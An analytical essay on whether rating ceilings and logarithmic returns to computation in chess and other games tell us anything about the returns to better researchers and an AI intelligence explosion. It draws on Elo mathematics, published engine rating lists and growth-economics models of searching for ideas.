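# Whether bounded game values make game-playing returns a poor model of research

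## The argument from games to research

Programs that play chess, Go and checkers long ago overtook the best human players. They improved gradually over decades, while the computation available to them grew exponentially, and they can never play better than perfectly. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this record as a guide to research. They argue that if exponential growth in computing power improved play only gradually, and if that improvement has a limit, then AI systems that surpass every human scientist might not speed up science by much. Others reply that the rules of a board game fix a best possible result, and that research has no such limit.

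The dispute matters most for research on AI itself. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Much depends on the returns to researcher quality, meaning how much more progress better researchers make when their number and resources stay the same. Games look like useful evidence because they are among the few intellectual pursuits in which people have measured skill for decades, from beginners to well past the human champion.

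### Perfect play

Tic-tac-toe is a simple example. It can be solved by working backwards from the finished boards, each of which is a win, a loss or a draw. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that player wins, and a loss if every move leads to one that player loses. Otherwise it is a draw. The empty board turns out to be a draw, so a draw is the game-theoretic value of tic-tac-toe, meaning the result when both sides play perfectly. A move can preserve or worsen a position's value for the player who makes it, but never improve it, so perfect play means never making a move that worsens it. A child can learn to do this, and after that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat that child.

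Checkers is the same kind of game, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that it too is a draw. In a project that began in 1989, they worked backwards to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until they had settled the value of every line that mattered for the proof. The resulting strategy never loses with either colour, but the project did not find the value of every possible position.

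Marion Tinsley, the greatest human checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. The headroom in checkers, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, therefore looks small, although a record against fallible opponents overstates a player's strength because they sometimes fail to punish mistakes. Nobody knows the headroom in chess, which has a game-theoretic value that nobody has proved. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that checkers has roughly the square root of the number of positions in chess, and they expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time.

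### Strength and computation

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will score, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 100-point rating lead should score 64% of the points, according to the computer scientist Edward Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2018). The same formula gives about 91% for a 400-point lead. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of zero does not mean a player has no skill.

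In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. For Go, the figure was 246. A chess program that gains 242 points should score about 80% against its earlier self, but each further gain of 242 points requires another tenfold increase in computation. This pattern is called logarithmic returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output.

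This pattern is unsurprising given how chess programs work. A program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. With ten moves available at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Better search methods skip many of these positions, but even in the best case the standard method only halves the exponent, so each further turn still multiplies the number of positions to examine. However, the 242-point figure is a correlation across different programs, and part of the gain may come from better software that arrived alongside the faster machines.

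### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from games to research runs as follows.

1. Game programs gained strength only logarithmically in computation.
2. Their strength has a ceiling, a level of performance that no amount of skill or computation can exceed.
3. Research resembles games in the way its results depend on ability.
4. So researchers far above the human maximum would add little.

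Not everyone who argues this way relies on every step. In one post, Felten used only the logarithmic premise and the resemblance. He observed that exponential growth in hardware and algorithms had produced nearly linear growth in Elo ratings over more than thirty years, and asked what would follow if designing better machines were like chess. He raised the ceiling in his next post, the one on Elo ratings, as a separate point about chess.

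Diminishing returns and a ceiling on output are separate claims. Suppose each unit of effort adds half as much as the one before: 1, then 1/2, then 1/4. The total never passes 2, so there is a ceiling. Now suppose the second unit adds 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, which is what logarithmic returns look like unit by unit. This total has no ceiling, but it takes 12,367 units to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. Output could also have a ceiling without diminishing returns before it, if it rose in strict proportion to effort and then stopped.

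The standard objection, that games have a fixed best result and research has none, therefore bears directly only on the ceiling. Someone could accept the objection and still hold that each step forward in research will require ten times the resources of the last. Thompson and colleagues also found logarithmic returns to computing power in weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where programs have no opponent and no game-theoretic value to play for.

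The conclusion requires a ceiling just above the best human researchers, but the premise is only that a ceiling exists.

The argument depends most on its least supported premise, that designing machines resembles playing chess. The chess data relate computation to playing strength, while the conclusion relates researchers' ability to the progress they make. To get from one to the other, Felten substituted a machine's intelligence for computation, and its performance at designing other machines for the Elo rating. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but chess results can't test it. Felten acknowledged that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design is like chess, though he called the resemblance very plausible based on his background in complexity theory. He claimed only to have cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably".

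### Three senses of "bounded"

People who call games bounded can mean any of three things, and the argument changes with the meaning.

The weakest objection to using games as a model of research is that a game has few possible outcomes. Chess has only a win, a draw and a loss, but this doesn't limit how skilled a player can become. Two teams competing to build the faster computer can also only win, tie or lose, yet the contest sets no limit on how fast their computers can get.

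A game can also have a fixed best result, called its game-theoretic value. This limits skill, because a player who never makes a move that worsens the result they can force cannot do better against a perfect opponent. But it doesn't determine how far human players are from that limit or how much effort it would take to reach it. Tic-tac-toe, checkers and chess all have such a value, yet the room for improvement above the best human ranges from none in tic-tac-toe to a large, unknown amount in chess.

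Lastly, there may be an Elo rating that no player can exceed. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts this limit at around 4000. He assumes that chess is a draw with perfect play, and reasons that a strong enough program will always be able to steer the game to a draw. In 2018, Felten put the limit near 3600 and expected progress to level off within a few years. Neither number follows from the rules of chess alone, because a rating also depends on the player's opponents. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, reported that programs had kept improving for at least 14 years after passing the human range, reaching 3558 by July 2020, and that she knew of no particular upper bound.

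Critics who call research unbounded usually mean that it has no fixed best result, as games do, not that it has more possible outcomes. The highest possible rating matters mainly because it affects how much we can infer about skill from a flattening curve of ratings.

### What sets research apart

The first difference critics point to is that no rule sets a limit on how good a battery, a vaccine or a learning algorithm can be, or on what the best theory of anything would be worth. This is true of research as a whole, but not of every part of it. A fixed-objective problem, in which the goal and the measure of success are given in advance, may well have a provable optimum. For example, there is a known minimum number of comparisons that any method needs to sort a list by comparing its items. Physics sets limits even outside such cases. The critics need only the weaker claim that these limits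 mostly lie far beyond what human researchers have reached, which one would have to check field by field.

Researchers can also choose their problems. A chess player has to keep playing a bad position, while a scientist can drop a line of work that has stopped producing results and take up one that nobody has tried. This freedom also casts doubt on the logarithmic premise. Returns may fall steeply within every problem but much less steeply for someone who keeps moving to new ones, provided that new ones keep turning up and that better researchers are better at finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, makes the related point in *Logical game* that a chess player in the real world could bribe or drug the opponent, so chess is a narrow domain only if one imagines that nothing exists beyond the board.

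Finally, research results can improve the researcher. Winning a game of chess doesn't change the program, but a better training method goes into the next AI system, which may then find an even better method. Returns still diminish despite this feedback loop, and the loop's effect depends on how steeply they do, though critics often treat the loop itself as the decisive difference between games and research.

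### An exchange from 2022

In a 2022 debate on a web forum, a sceptic about rapid self-improvement listed several reasons for doubt. One was that the returns to cognitive investment fall off steeply in some domains, perhaps exponentially. Another was that the best humans may be closer to a superintelligence than to ordinary people. The sceptic's example was Magnus Carlsen, who is closer in Elo to the chess program Stockfish than to the median human.

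Carlsen's rating is indeed closer to Stockfish's than to an average player's. Thompson and colleagues give his peak rating as 2882 and Stockfish's 2021 rating as 3547, a gap of 665 points, while an average player, rated about 1500, is nearly 1,400 points below him. But a 665-point gap is still large enough that, under the Elo formula, Carlsen would be expected to score only about 2% of the points against Stockfish.

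The replies focused on the ceiling in games. One reader was ready to believe the claim about Carlsen because chess and Go are bounded domains, and more intelligence doesn't help a player who has already solved chess. This reader thought that a rating above 4500 might be impossible and that the real world is probably different. Another argued that chess ratings must have a ceiling. A 100-point lead should give the same advantage at every level, but two programs rated 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 would surely draw every game, so such ratings can't exist. In this reader's view, the rules of chess determine where the ceiling lies, so its location is not evidence of how intelligent the players are. The same reader supposed that reality also has a ceiling, but one much too high for any AI to approach soon.

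These are good answers to the use of Carlsen as evidence, but they don't address the claim about falling returns. The reader who had called chess bounded responded to that claim separately. He or she found it far from obvious and asked for examples, but conceded that if it were true, a self-improving AI would soon hit "a ceiling of diminishing returns". The phrase conflates diminishing returns with a ceiling, as the original post did in a way. Returns that fall exponentially with each unit of effort add up to a ceiling, like the series 1, 1/2, 1/4. The chess record shows logarithmic returns, which do not, so the sceptic had claimed more than the evidence from chess programs supports.

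### What the answer would change

The philosopher Thorstad rejects the hypothesis behind forecasts of self-improving AI, which he describes as the claim that artificial agents will learn to improve their own intelligence and that this growth will then accelerate rapidly. He too cites the chess and Go data against it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

Felten put the effect of logarithmic returns into a formula. Let I be the intelligence of the machines that do the research. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of I, then after time T intelligence has grown roughly as T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Between time 100 and time 1,000, it rises about fifteenfold. If there were instead a ceiling on how fast even the best researchers could make progress,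 growth would be linear and the rise would be tenfold. Logarithmic returns and a ceiling are different kinds of premise, but in this model they limit growth to a similar degree, so refuting only the ceiling would still leave growth far short of an explosion.

However, the formula's result depends on the choice of scale. When readers objected, Felten acknowledged that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes the same predictions using ratios instead of differences. On that scale, the steady growth of chess strength is exponential. He preferred Elo as the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly along it. Those reasons concern how people like to sort chess players and have no bearing on how much a better research result is worth. When a reader objected that one can only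 rank players, so any number attached to their skill is arbitrary, Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess but answered that other tasks have clear natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition.

The choice of scale has large consequences. On the exponentiated scale, 242 points for each tenfold increase in computation means that the odds of winning quadruple, so strength grows as roughly the 0.6th power of computation. If this power replaces the logarithm in Felten's formula, the same chess data imply that intelligence grows as about the 2.5th power of time, rising more than three hundredfold between time 100 and time 1,000. Neither curve is an explosion in Good's sense, but a forecaster would plan very differently for each.

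## What a capped score does to measured skill

A game of chess is worth at most one point, however well the winner plays. Elo ratings try to recover differences in skill from these capped scores, using the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Players with equal ratings should score half the points each. An 800-point lead should bring 99% of the points and a 1,200-point lead 99.9%.

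Testers use the formula in reverse to turn a score into a rating difference, which works badly at the extremes. It takes many thousands of games to tell a player who scores 99.9% from one who scores 99.99%, and if a player wins every game, the formula gives no finite difference. Testers avoid this by matching each player against others of similar strength and adding up the differences. A program's rating can therefore keep rising long after it has begun to win every game against people. The ceiling on ratings comes from comparing a fallible player with a perfect one, and the one-point maximum doesn't create it by itself.

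### Why there is a highest rating

In his Princeton CITP post on Elo ratings, Felten imagined a player, Alice, who errs in 1% of positions, where an error is a move that worsens the result she could have forced. Each player makes 50 moves a game, so Alice averages one error every two games, and Felten supposed that half her games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, she would do as well as the opponent in those games and at worst lose the rest, so she would score at least 25%. Under the Elo formula, that puts her at most 191 points below the opponent, which Felten rounded to 200, so no player can be rated more than about 200 points above her.

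The argument holds even if chess is not a draw under perfect play. If White could force a win, an error-free Alice would win with White and lose with Black against a perfect opponent, averaging half a point a game, as she would if every game were drawn.

The argument holds even if Alice plays badly. A player who chose at random among 35 legal moves on each of 50 turns would very rarely play a perfect game, and the formula puts even this player within about 31,000 points of the top. So if the formula holds over such large gaps, any game of limited length with a fixed best result must have a rating ceiling. A useful estimate of that ceiling requires a good estimate of how often a strong player errs against a perfect opponent.

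### Ten times fewer errors

Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, the opponent plays perfectly, and any error loses the game. If a player errs independently with probability p on each of 50 moves, they draw with probability (1 − p)^50 and otherwise lose.

| Error rate per move | Games without an error | Score against perfect play | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 1,035 |
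| 1% | 60.5% | 30.3% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 47.6% | 17 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 49.8% | 2 |

Alice is now 145 points below perfect play instead of 191, because some of her games contain two or more errors and therefore more contain none.

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above, yet the rating gains shrink from 890 points to 128 and then to 15. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that progress had almost stopped, although the average number of moves per error had risen from 10 to 10,000. The gains shrink because the rating depends on the number of errors per game, and each tenfold cut removes fewer of them. The first cut lowers the average from 5 errors per game to 0.5, and the last lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. Removing one error per game is worth roughly 174 points when errors are common and about twice that when they are rare, which is too small an increase to make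 up the difference.

The length of the game determines where the flattening begins. If games were ten times as long, a player with a 0.1% error rate would be about as far below perfection as the 1% player is in the table. In a task of 5,000 steps that fails if any step is wrong, cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the chance of success from under 1% to 61%. The same cut gains 15 rating points in the 50-move game. Research projects vary in how many steps have to go right and in whether researchers can repair a mistake later, so the chess figures don't carry over to them.

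The assumption that every error loses is less severe than it sounds. In a drawn game, an error is by definition a move that turns a draw into a loss, and a perfect opponent always takes advantage. The assumption of a constant error rate is more doubtful. Players err more in difficult positions, which a perfect opponent could seek out. If this raised Alice's error rate from 1% to 3%, she would be 365 points below perfect play instead of 145.

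Draws compress ratings in real matches too. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan discussed AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It won 28 games against the chess engine Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, but this 64% score amounts to a rating lead of only about 100 points. AlphaZero was less than 700 points ahead of the best humans in chess and more than 1,500 ahead in shogi, and its forerunner AlphaGo Zero had a similar lead in Go. Regan attributed the difference to how common draws are in chess. The smaller lead in chess is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero surpassed people by less in chess than in shogi.

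### The choice of scale

The exponentiated scale, which Felten called ExpElo, converts each Elo rating R to 10^(R/400). If two players have ExpElo ratings A and B, the first player's expected score is A/(A + B), so the scale measures strength in odds. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player 400 Elo points ahead should be ten times as likely to win. Felten put the historical growth of chess programs at 50 Elo points a year, which is 33% a year on the ExpElo scale, or a 5,600-fold gain over thirty years. Both scales give the same predictions, so match results can't be used to determine which is right.

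Match scores show how often the better player wins as well as who is better, so the reader who told Felten that one can only rank players slightly overstated the point. But the scores can't show whether the step from a rating of 1500 to 1700 takes as much skill as the step from 3300 to 3500. Another reader raised a similar question about maths tests, asking whether a pupil who gets 75% is 50% better at maths than one who gets 50%.

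Even an error rate, Felten's example of a natural measure, can be read on different scales. In the table above, it falls by a factor of ten each time, which looks like steady progress, but the drops in percentage points are 9, 0.9 and 0.09, which looks like a sharp slowdown. One reader added that percentage scores in image recognition tend to level off because systems solve the easy cases first, leaving only the hard ones.

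A claim that returns are "flat" is therefore incomplete without a unit and a reason to care about that unit. People who bet on matches have good reason to care about scores, and for them the last tenfold cut in errors is almost worthless. Estimating what better researchers would contribute requires a unit for the value of research results, which no chess scale provides. The 242 Elo points that Thompson and colleagues associated with each tenfold increase in computation don't measure that value either. The existence of a ceiling doesn't depend on the scale, because relabelling the ratings leaves the best player best. It changes only how far away the ceiling looks and how quickly programs seem to approach it.

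### Regan's estimate of perfect play

Felten took his figure for the ceiling, about 3600, from Regan's work. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, rated players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. He used the chess program Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in tournament games and measured how much worse the players' choices were than the program's best move. Among players rated between 2200 and 2700, the average error fell from 0.088 to 0.057 as ratings rose, on a scale derived from the value of a pawn. He fitted a straight line to these data:

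rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

A player who made no errors would have a rating of 3571. As a check, Regan assumed that a 2800-rated player, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. That 1% score implies a gap of about 800 points, so a perfect player's rating would again be just under 3600. This is Felten's argument with Kramnik in place of Alice, and it depends on the assumed draw rate.

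The straight line extends far beyond the data. The distance from the best players' average error to zero is nearly twice the range of errors Regan used to fit the line. Zero error also means only that Rybka found nothing to improve. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth wanted programs far enough ahead of the best humans to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. Such a program is strong enough to judge people but not to locate perfect play. When Regan examined ten of AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish, the program Komodo's choices matched 68.5% of Stockfish's moves and only 59.5% of AlphaZero's. Regan thought ten games were too few for firm conclusions, but they illustrate how a winner can depart from the judging program's choices more often than the loser does.

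In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan defended a ceiling of 3500 to 3600 in another way, by assuming that a slightly randomised version of a champion program could score at least 10–15% against any opponent. The ratings he preferred, from the TCEC computer championship, put Stockfish at 3226, which gives a ceiling between about 3530 and 3610. But CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, rated the leading programs above 3400, and the same assumption then gives a ceiling above 3700.

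Regan raised the estimate in his course notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He reasoned that if Stockfish 17 can score 25% against every possible opponent, no opponent can be rated more than 200 points above it, so the ceiling is no higher than the 3800s. He considered anything from 3500 to 4000 reasonable. His extrapolations from move quality had ranged much more widely, from 3193 using one measure of average error to above 5000 using agreement with the program's first choice. He also warned that his data can distinguish levels of play only up to about 3100. An estimate that adds a margin to the best current program's rating will tend to rise as programs improve, so it is little help in predicting when they will stop improving.

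A reader of the 2017 post objected that perfect play may not earn the highest possible rating. If chess is a draw, many positions offer several moves that preserve the draw. A perfect player who picked among them at random would never lose, but might draw so often against weaker opponents that its rating fell below Stockfish's. To get the highest rating, a player would look for the moves most likely to provoke mistakes. The reader thought 3600 might be right for programs that people could build, but that a player with unlimited computation might be rated far higher. Regan replied that his assumption already covered every strategy, and that any opponent who scored more than 90% against the randomised Stockfish would refute it. The assumption can therefore be tested, but only by building a much stronger opponent.

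Regan also proposed measuring errors directly. Researchers have tabulated perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so one could give a program these positions without the tables and count its mistakes. Some of the positions take more than 500 moves to win, and he thought no program of the time would find many of the required moves. This test would measure distance from perfect play without a rating scale, but only in endgames.

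### Why rating lists disagree

Only differences between ratings matter, so anyone compiling a rating list has to choose a fixed point. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between versions of Stockfish, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks programs so much stronger than people can't be given realistic human ratings. The Stockfish developers also think it is almost impossible to rate their program on a human scale.

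A program's rating also depends on the conditions of play. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3829 in Chess324, another variant. Sixteen programs were above 4000 on the Fischer random list. This doesn't refute Friedel's claim that no player will ever exceed 4000, because those ratings come from a chess variant and have no fixed relation to human ones. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported that Lc0 was the first program to pass 3600 on that list, but Lc0 hadn't passed Felten's ceiling either.

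Even the spacing between ratings varies. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the chess programmer Kaufman noted that two rating lists agreed for programs near 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for programs at the level of strong amateurs. He attributed this to the compilers' statistical methods. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, he argued that matches between programs exaggerate the differences that would appear among people. One likely reason is that testers assign openings at random, whereas a weaker human player often steers towards a draw.

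### Ratings since the forecast

Felten's forecast started from ratings of around 3400 for Stockfish and perhaps 3500 for AlphaZero in January 2018. If ratings grew by 50 points a year, engines would reach his ceiling in only a couple more years. The best check on this forecast is a single series of ratings measured under constant testing conditions. Computer Chess Index (2026) provides one, using three time limits, each of which gives a player a fixed amount of time for the whole game plus a small addition per move.

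| Stockfish version | Released | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

Stockfish gained between 268 and 470 points over these eight years, depending on the time limit. The couple of years in Felten's prediction ended in 2020, just as the program made its largest jump. Between versions 11 and 12, its developers had added a neural network to evaluate positions. Progress slowed later. From version 16 to version 18, Stockfish gained only 20 to 44 points, or about 8 to 17 a year, which looks more like the levelling off Felten expected.

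Pohl's matches from the same period, which used openings designed to reduce draws, had different results. White won 36.4% of 27,000 games and Black won only 40 games, so a program gains ground by winning as White and drawing as Black. A small error is more likely to change the result from these openings than from an even start. Odds games apply the same idea with much larger handicaps.

On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 35 points from version 16 to 17, 29 from 17 to 18 and 30 from 18 to 19, each with a margin of error of several points. It made these gains even though Pohl allows 30 minutes a game and longer time limits usually narrow the gaps between versions. The last gain took about seven months, while the earlier two took more than a year each. The developers' own tests also show steady gains of up to 46 points each for Stockfish 17 and 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, all over the previous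 major version. At least part of the recent slowdown therefore seems to come from the way testers measure strength.

Stockfish's developers have also described progress in terms of analysis speed, which does not depend on game scores. They reported that Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. In the Computer Chess Index series, the two versions differ by 61 to 113 points.

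## Research as a search for ideas

Chess ratings measure who tends to beat whom, but not the value of a result. Growth economists have a model of research that includes this value. In the model, researchers come up with ideas at random, some better than others, and the economy uses the best one found so far. We can use the model to work out when the returns to more research have a ceiling, when they are logarithmic, and when they follow some other pattern.

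### Keeping the best idea

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a model of this kind to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant and productivity had grown no faster than before, even though research employment had risen sharply over forty years.

In his model, an idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a probability distribution. An inventor gets a patent only if the idea beats every earlier idea for the same product. After n ideas for a product, each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has a 1/n chance of earning a patent. Similarly, a town with a stable climate has a 1% chance of a record high on its hundredth day of measurements. Researchers therefore need more and more ideas for each patent, and the workforce must grow to keep the flow of patents constant.

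The expected number of records in n ideas is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. That is about 7.5 records in the first thousand ideas and 14.4 in the first million. The distribution the ideas come from does not affect these numbers, only how much each record improves on the last.

### The upper tail

Going from a thousand ideas to a million produces about seven new records. How much they add depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their value rises.

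*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives a general rule that when n is large, the best of n ideas tends to lie near the value that a single idea has a 1/n chance of exceeding.

- If values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution), the chance of exceeding x is 1 − x, so the best idea lies near 1 − 1/n.
- If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) (an exponential distribution), the best idea lies near ln n.
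- If the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α) (a Pareto distribution, or power law), the best idea lies near n^(1/α). A smaller α means that very good ideas are less rare.

The table gives the average value of the best idea for these and two other distributions. Each row has its own unit, so only the change along a row matters.

| Distribution of values | Growth of the best idea | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
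|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | approaches 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Gompertz | ln(ln n) | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Normal, mean 0 | √(ln n) | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln n | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 10 | n^(1/10) | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | n^(1/2) | 56 | 1,770 |

With uniform values, the seven new records together add less than 0.001. With exponential values, each record beats the last by 1 on average, however high the last one was. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, a typical record multiplies the previous best by about 1.65, so seven such records multiply it by roughly 30.

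Only the uniform distribution has a ceiling. Exponential values have no upper limit, yet each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds the same 2.3 units, which is the pattern in the chess data. Proof that research has no ceiling would therefore not rule out logarithmic returns. Returns can even be worse than logarithmic without a ceiling, as with the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life expectancy.

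A power law doesn't guarantee large returns either. In a working-paper version of his model, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum noted that econometric estimates of the effect of research on productivity generally put 1/α below 0.1, which means an α above 10. At α = 10, a thousandfold increase in ideas only doubles the value of the best one. An exponential distribution with mean 1 gives nearly as large an increase over the same range. The difference becomes clear only after another thousandfold increase in ideas, which doubles the best value again under the power law but raises it by about half under the exponential. Telling power-law growth from logarithmic growth could therefore take a very long record of research.

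A ceiling does not guarantee poor returns either. Suppose the values of ideas follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, capped at 10,000. Only about one in a hundred searches through a million ideas would reach the cap. The rest would have the same steep returns as if there were no cap.

Nobody has observed the tail directly. Kortum inferred a Pareto distribution because, in his model, no other distribution turns a constant flow of patents into steady percentage growth in productivity. The inference fails if the number of ideas has grown faster than he assumed.

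### Ideas made from other ideas

The number of ideas might grow very fast if researchers make new ones by combining old ones. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to get new ones. Each successful new variety can then be used in further crosses. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

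Jones combined this picture with Kortum's. He compares ideas to recipes, each of which includes or leaves out each available ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and twenty make about a million, the same step as in the table. If recipe values are exponentially distributed, the value of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does productivity, and the model no longer needs a Pareto distribution.

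But someone has to evaluate the recipes, and a twenty-first ingredient adds another million of them. If each took the same effort to evaluate, returns to effort would be logarithmic again. Jones answers that people can reject most bad combinations immediately. He quotes the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most possible combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". He also points to chess grandmasters, who face a huge number of possible lines and still often find the move that a computer ranks highest after searching billions of them.

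Jones uses chess as evidence that skill can overcome an enormous search space. But grandmasters show only that experts can discard bad options quickly at the depth people play at. Jones's argument requires experts to keep doing so as the number of options grows rapidly. Chess programs also skip most possible lines, yet their strength has grown only logarithmically with computation.

In Kortum's model, each patent is a percentage improvement, so a constant flow of patents is enough for steady growth, whereas in Jones's the improvements are small and the flow has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. In 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received slightly more in the United States. Changes in patent law may explain some of the rise, so Jones also looked at a count of breakthrough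 patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

Jones thinks the evidence favours thin tails, though he grants that nobody has a solid measure of innovation. If he is right, returns to the number of ideas are close to logarithmic, and growth has continued because the number of ideas has exploded. He may still overstate the returns, because he treats the value of each recipe as independent of the others. Recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar values, so a million near-copies would be worth much less than a million separate attempts.

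### More ideas or better ideas

Neither model distinguishes better researchers from worse ones. In his working paper, Kortum assumes that every researcher has ideas at the same rate and from the same distribution, and he deliberately prevents researchers from choosing which product to work on. The models relate progress to the number of researchers, while the argument from games concerns returns to researcher quality. Applying the models to that argument requires an assumption about what a better researcher does differently.

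A better researcher might have more ideas in the same time. If the values of ideas are exponentially distributed, someone ten times as fast gains 2.3 units over a colleague. A researcher who can recognise and discard the worst 90% of ideas without spending any time on them does as well as one with ten times as many ideas, because they examine only the top tenth.

Suppose instead that each of the researcher's ideas is worth twice as much as a colleague's. The best of a thousand is then worth about 15 instead of 7.5, and the colleague would need about 1.8 million ideas to match it. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, where returns to quantity are much steeper, the colleague would need only four times as many ideas. Quality is therefore more valuable when returns to quantity are logarithmic, because matching it takes so many more ideas.

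This helps the critics of the argument from games only if some researchers draw from a better distribution. One way to find out is to check whether their advantage is larger among the best results than among merely good ones, since speed alone can't explain that difference. A researcher who is ten times as fast has ten times as many ideas above any given value, while one whose ideas are worth twice as much has about 12 times as many above a value of 5 and almost 150 times as many above 10.

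Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ranked ways of adding intelligence in a similar order, with additional minds last, larger or faster minds above them, and better-designed minds first. He argued that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. The comparison is good evidence that quantity can't always replace quality, but it comes from the range below human ability and doesn't show how much a mind above that range would gain. He also didn't quantify his ranking.

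He also compared two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth as many floating-point operations per second. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computation, Deep Blue would have needed nearly 600 times as much computation as Rybka to reach the same rating. This rough figure leaves out Deep Blue's custom chess chips, which would make the contrast larger. Evidently, a much better program was possible despite logarithmic returns to computation. However, programmers spent more than a decade on the improvement, and the comparison doesn't measure the returns to their effort.

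### Rich domains

The models take the set of possible ideas as given. Yudkowsky's notion of a rich domain concerns whether anyone can know what that set contains. He calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search them all for the best, and people can't easily prove from its known mechanics that some event or goal is out of reach.

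Played by the rules, tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Chess meets the first, because nobody can search every line of play, but not the second, because the rules make many things impossible. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one.

A chess game between two people in a room meets both conditions, because nobody could list every way the players might cheat. Even tic-tac-toe played in person is richer in this sense than Go played strictly by its rules.

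Research is clearly rich by this definition, since nobody has a complete list of what a researcher might try. Games have such a list in their rules, which is a good reason not to infer a ceiling on research from the ceiling in games. But Yudkowsky developed the idea to discourage engineers from assuming that they had foreseen everything a superintelligent system could do. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on Arbital, a website where he wrote about AI safety, proposes only that people should assign at least a one-in-three chance to such a system having strategies they can't anticipate, and it doesn't derive the number. One unforeseen strategy may be enough to cause a safety failure, but estimating the returns to intelligence requires knowing what the unforeseen strategies are worth and how much harder each is to find than the last. Richness is therefore a reason to doubt the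 uniform row of the table, but it doesn't help to choose between the others.

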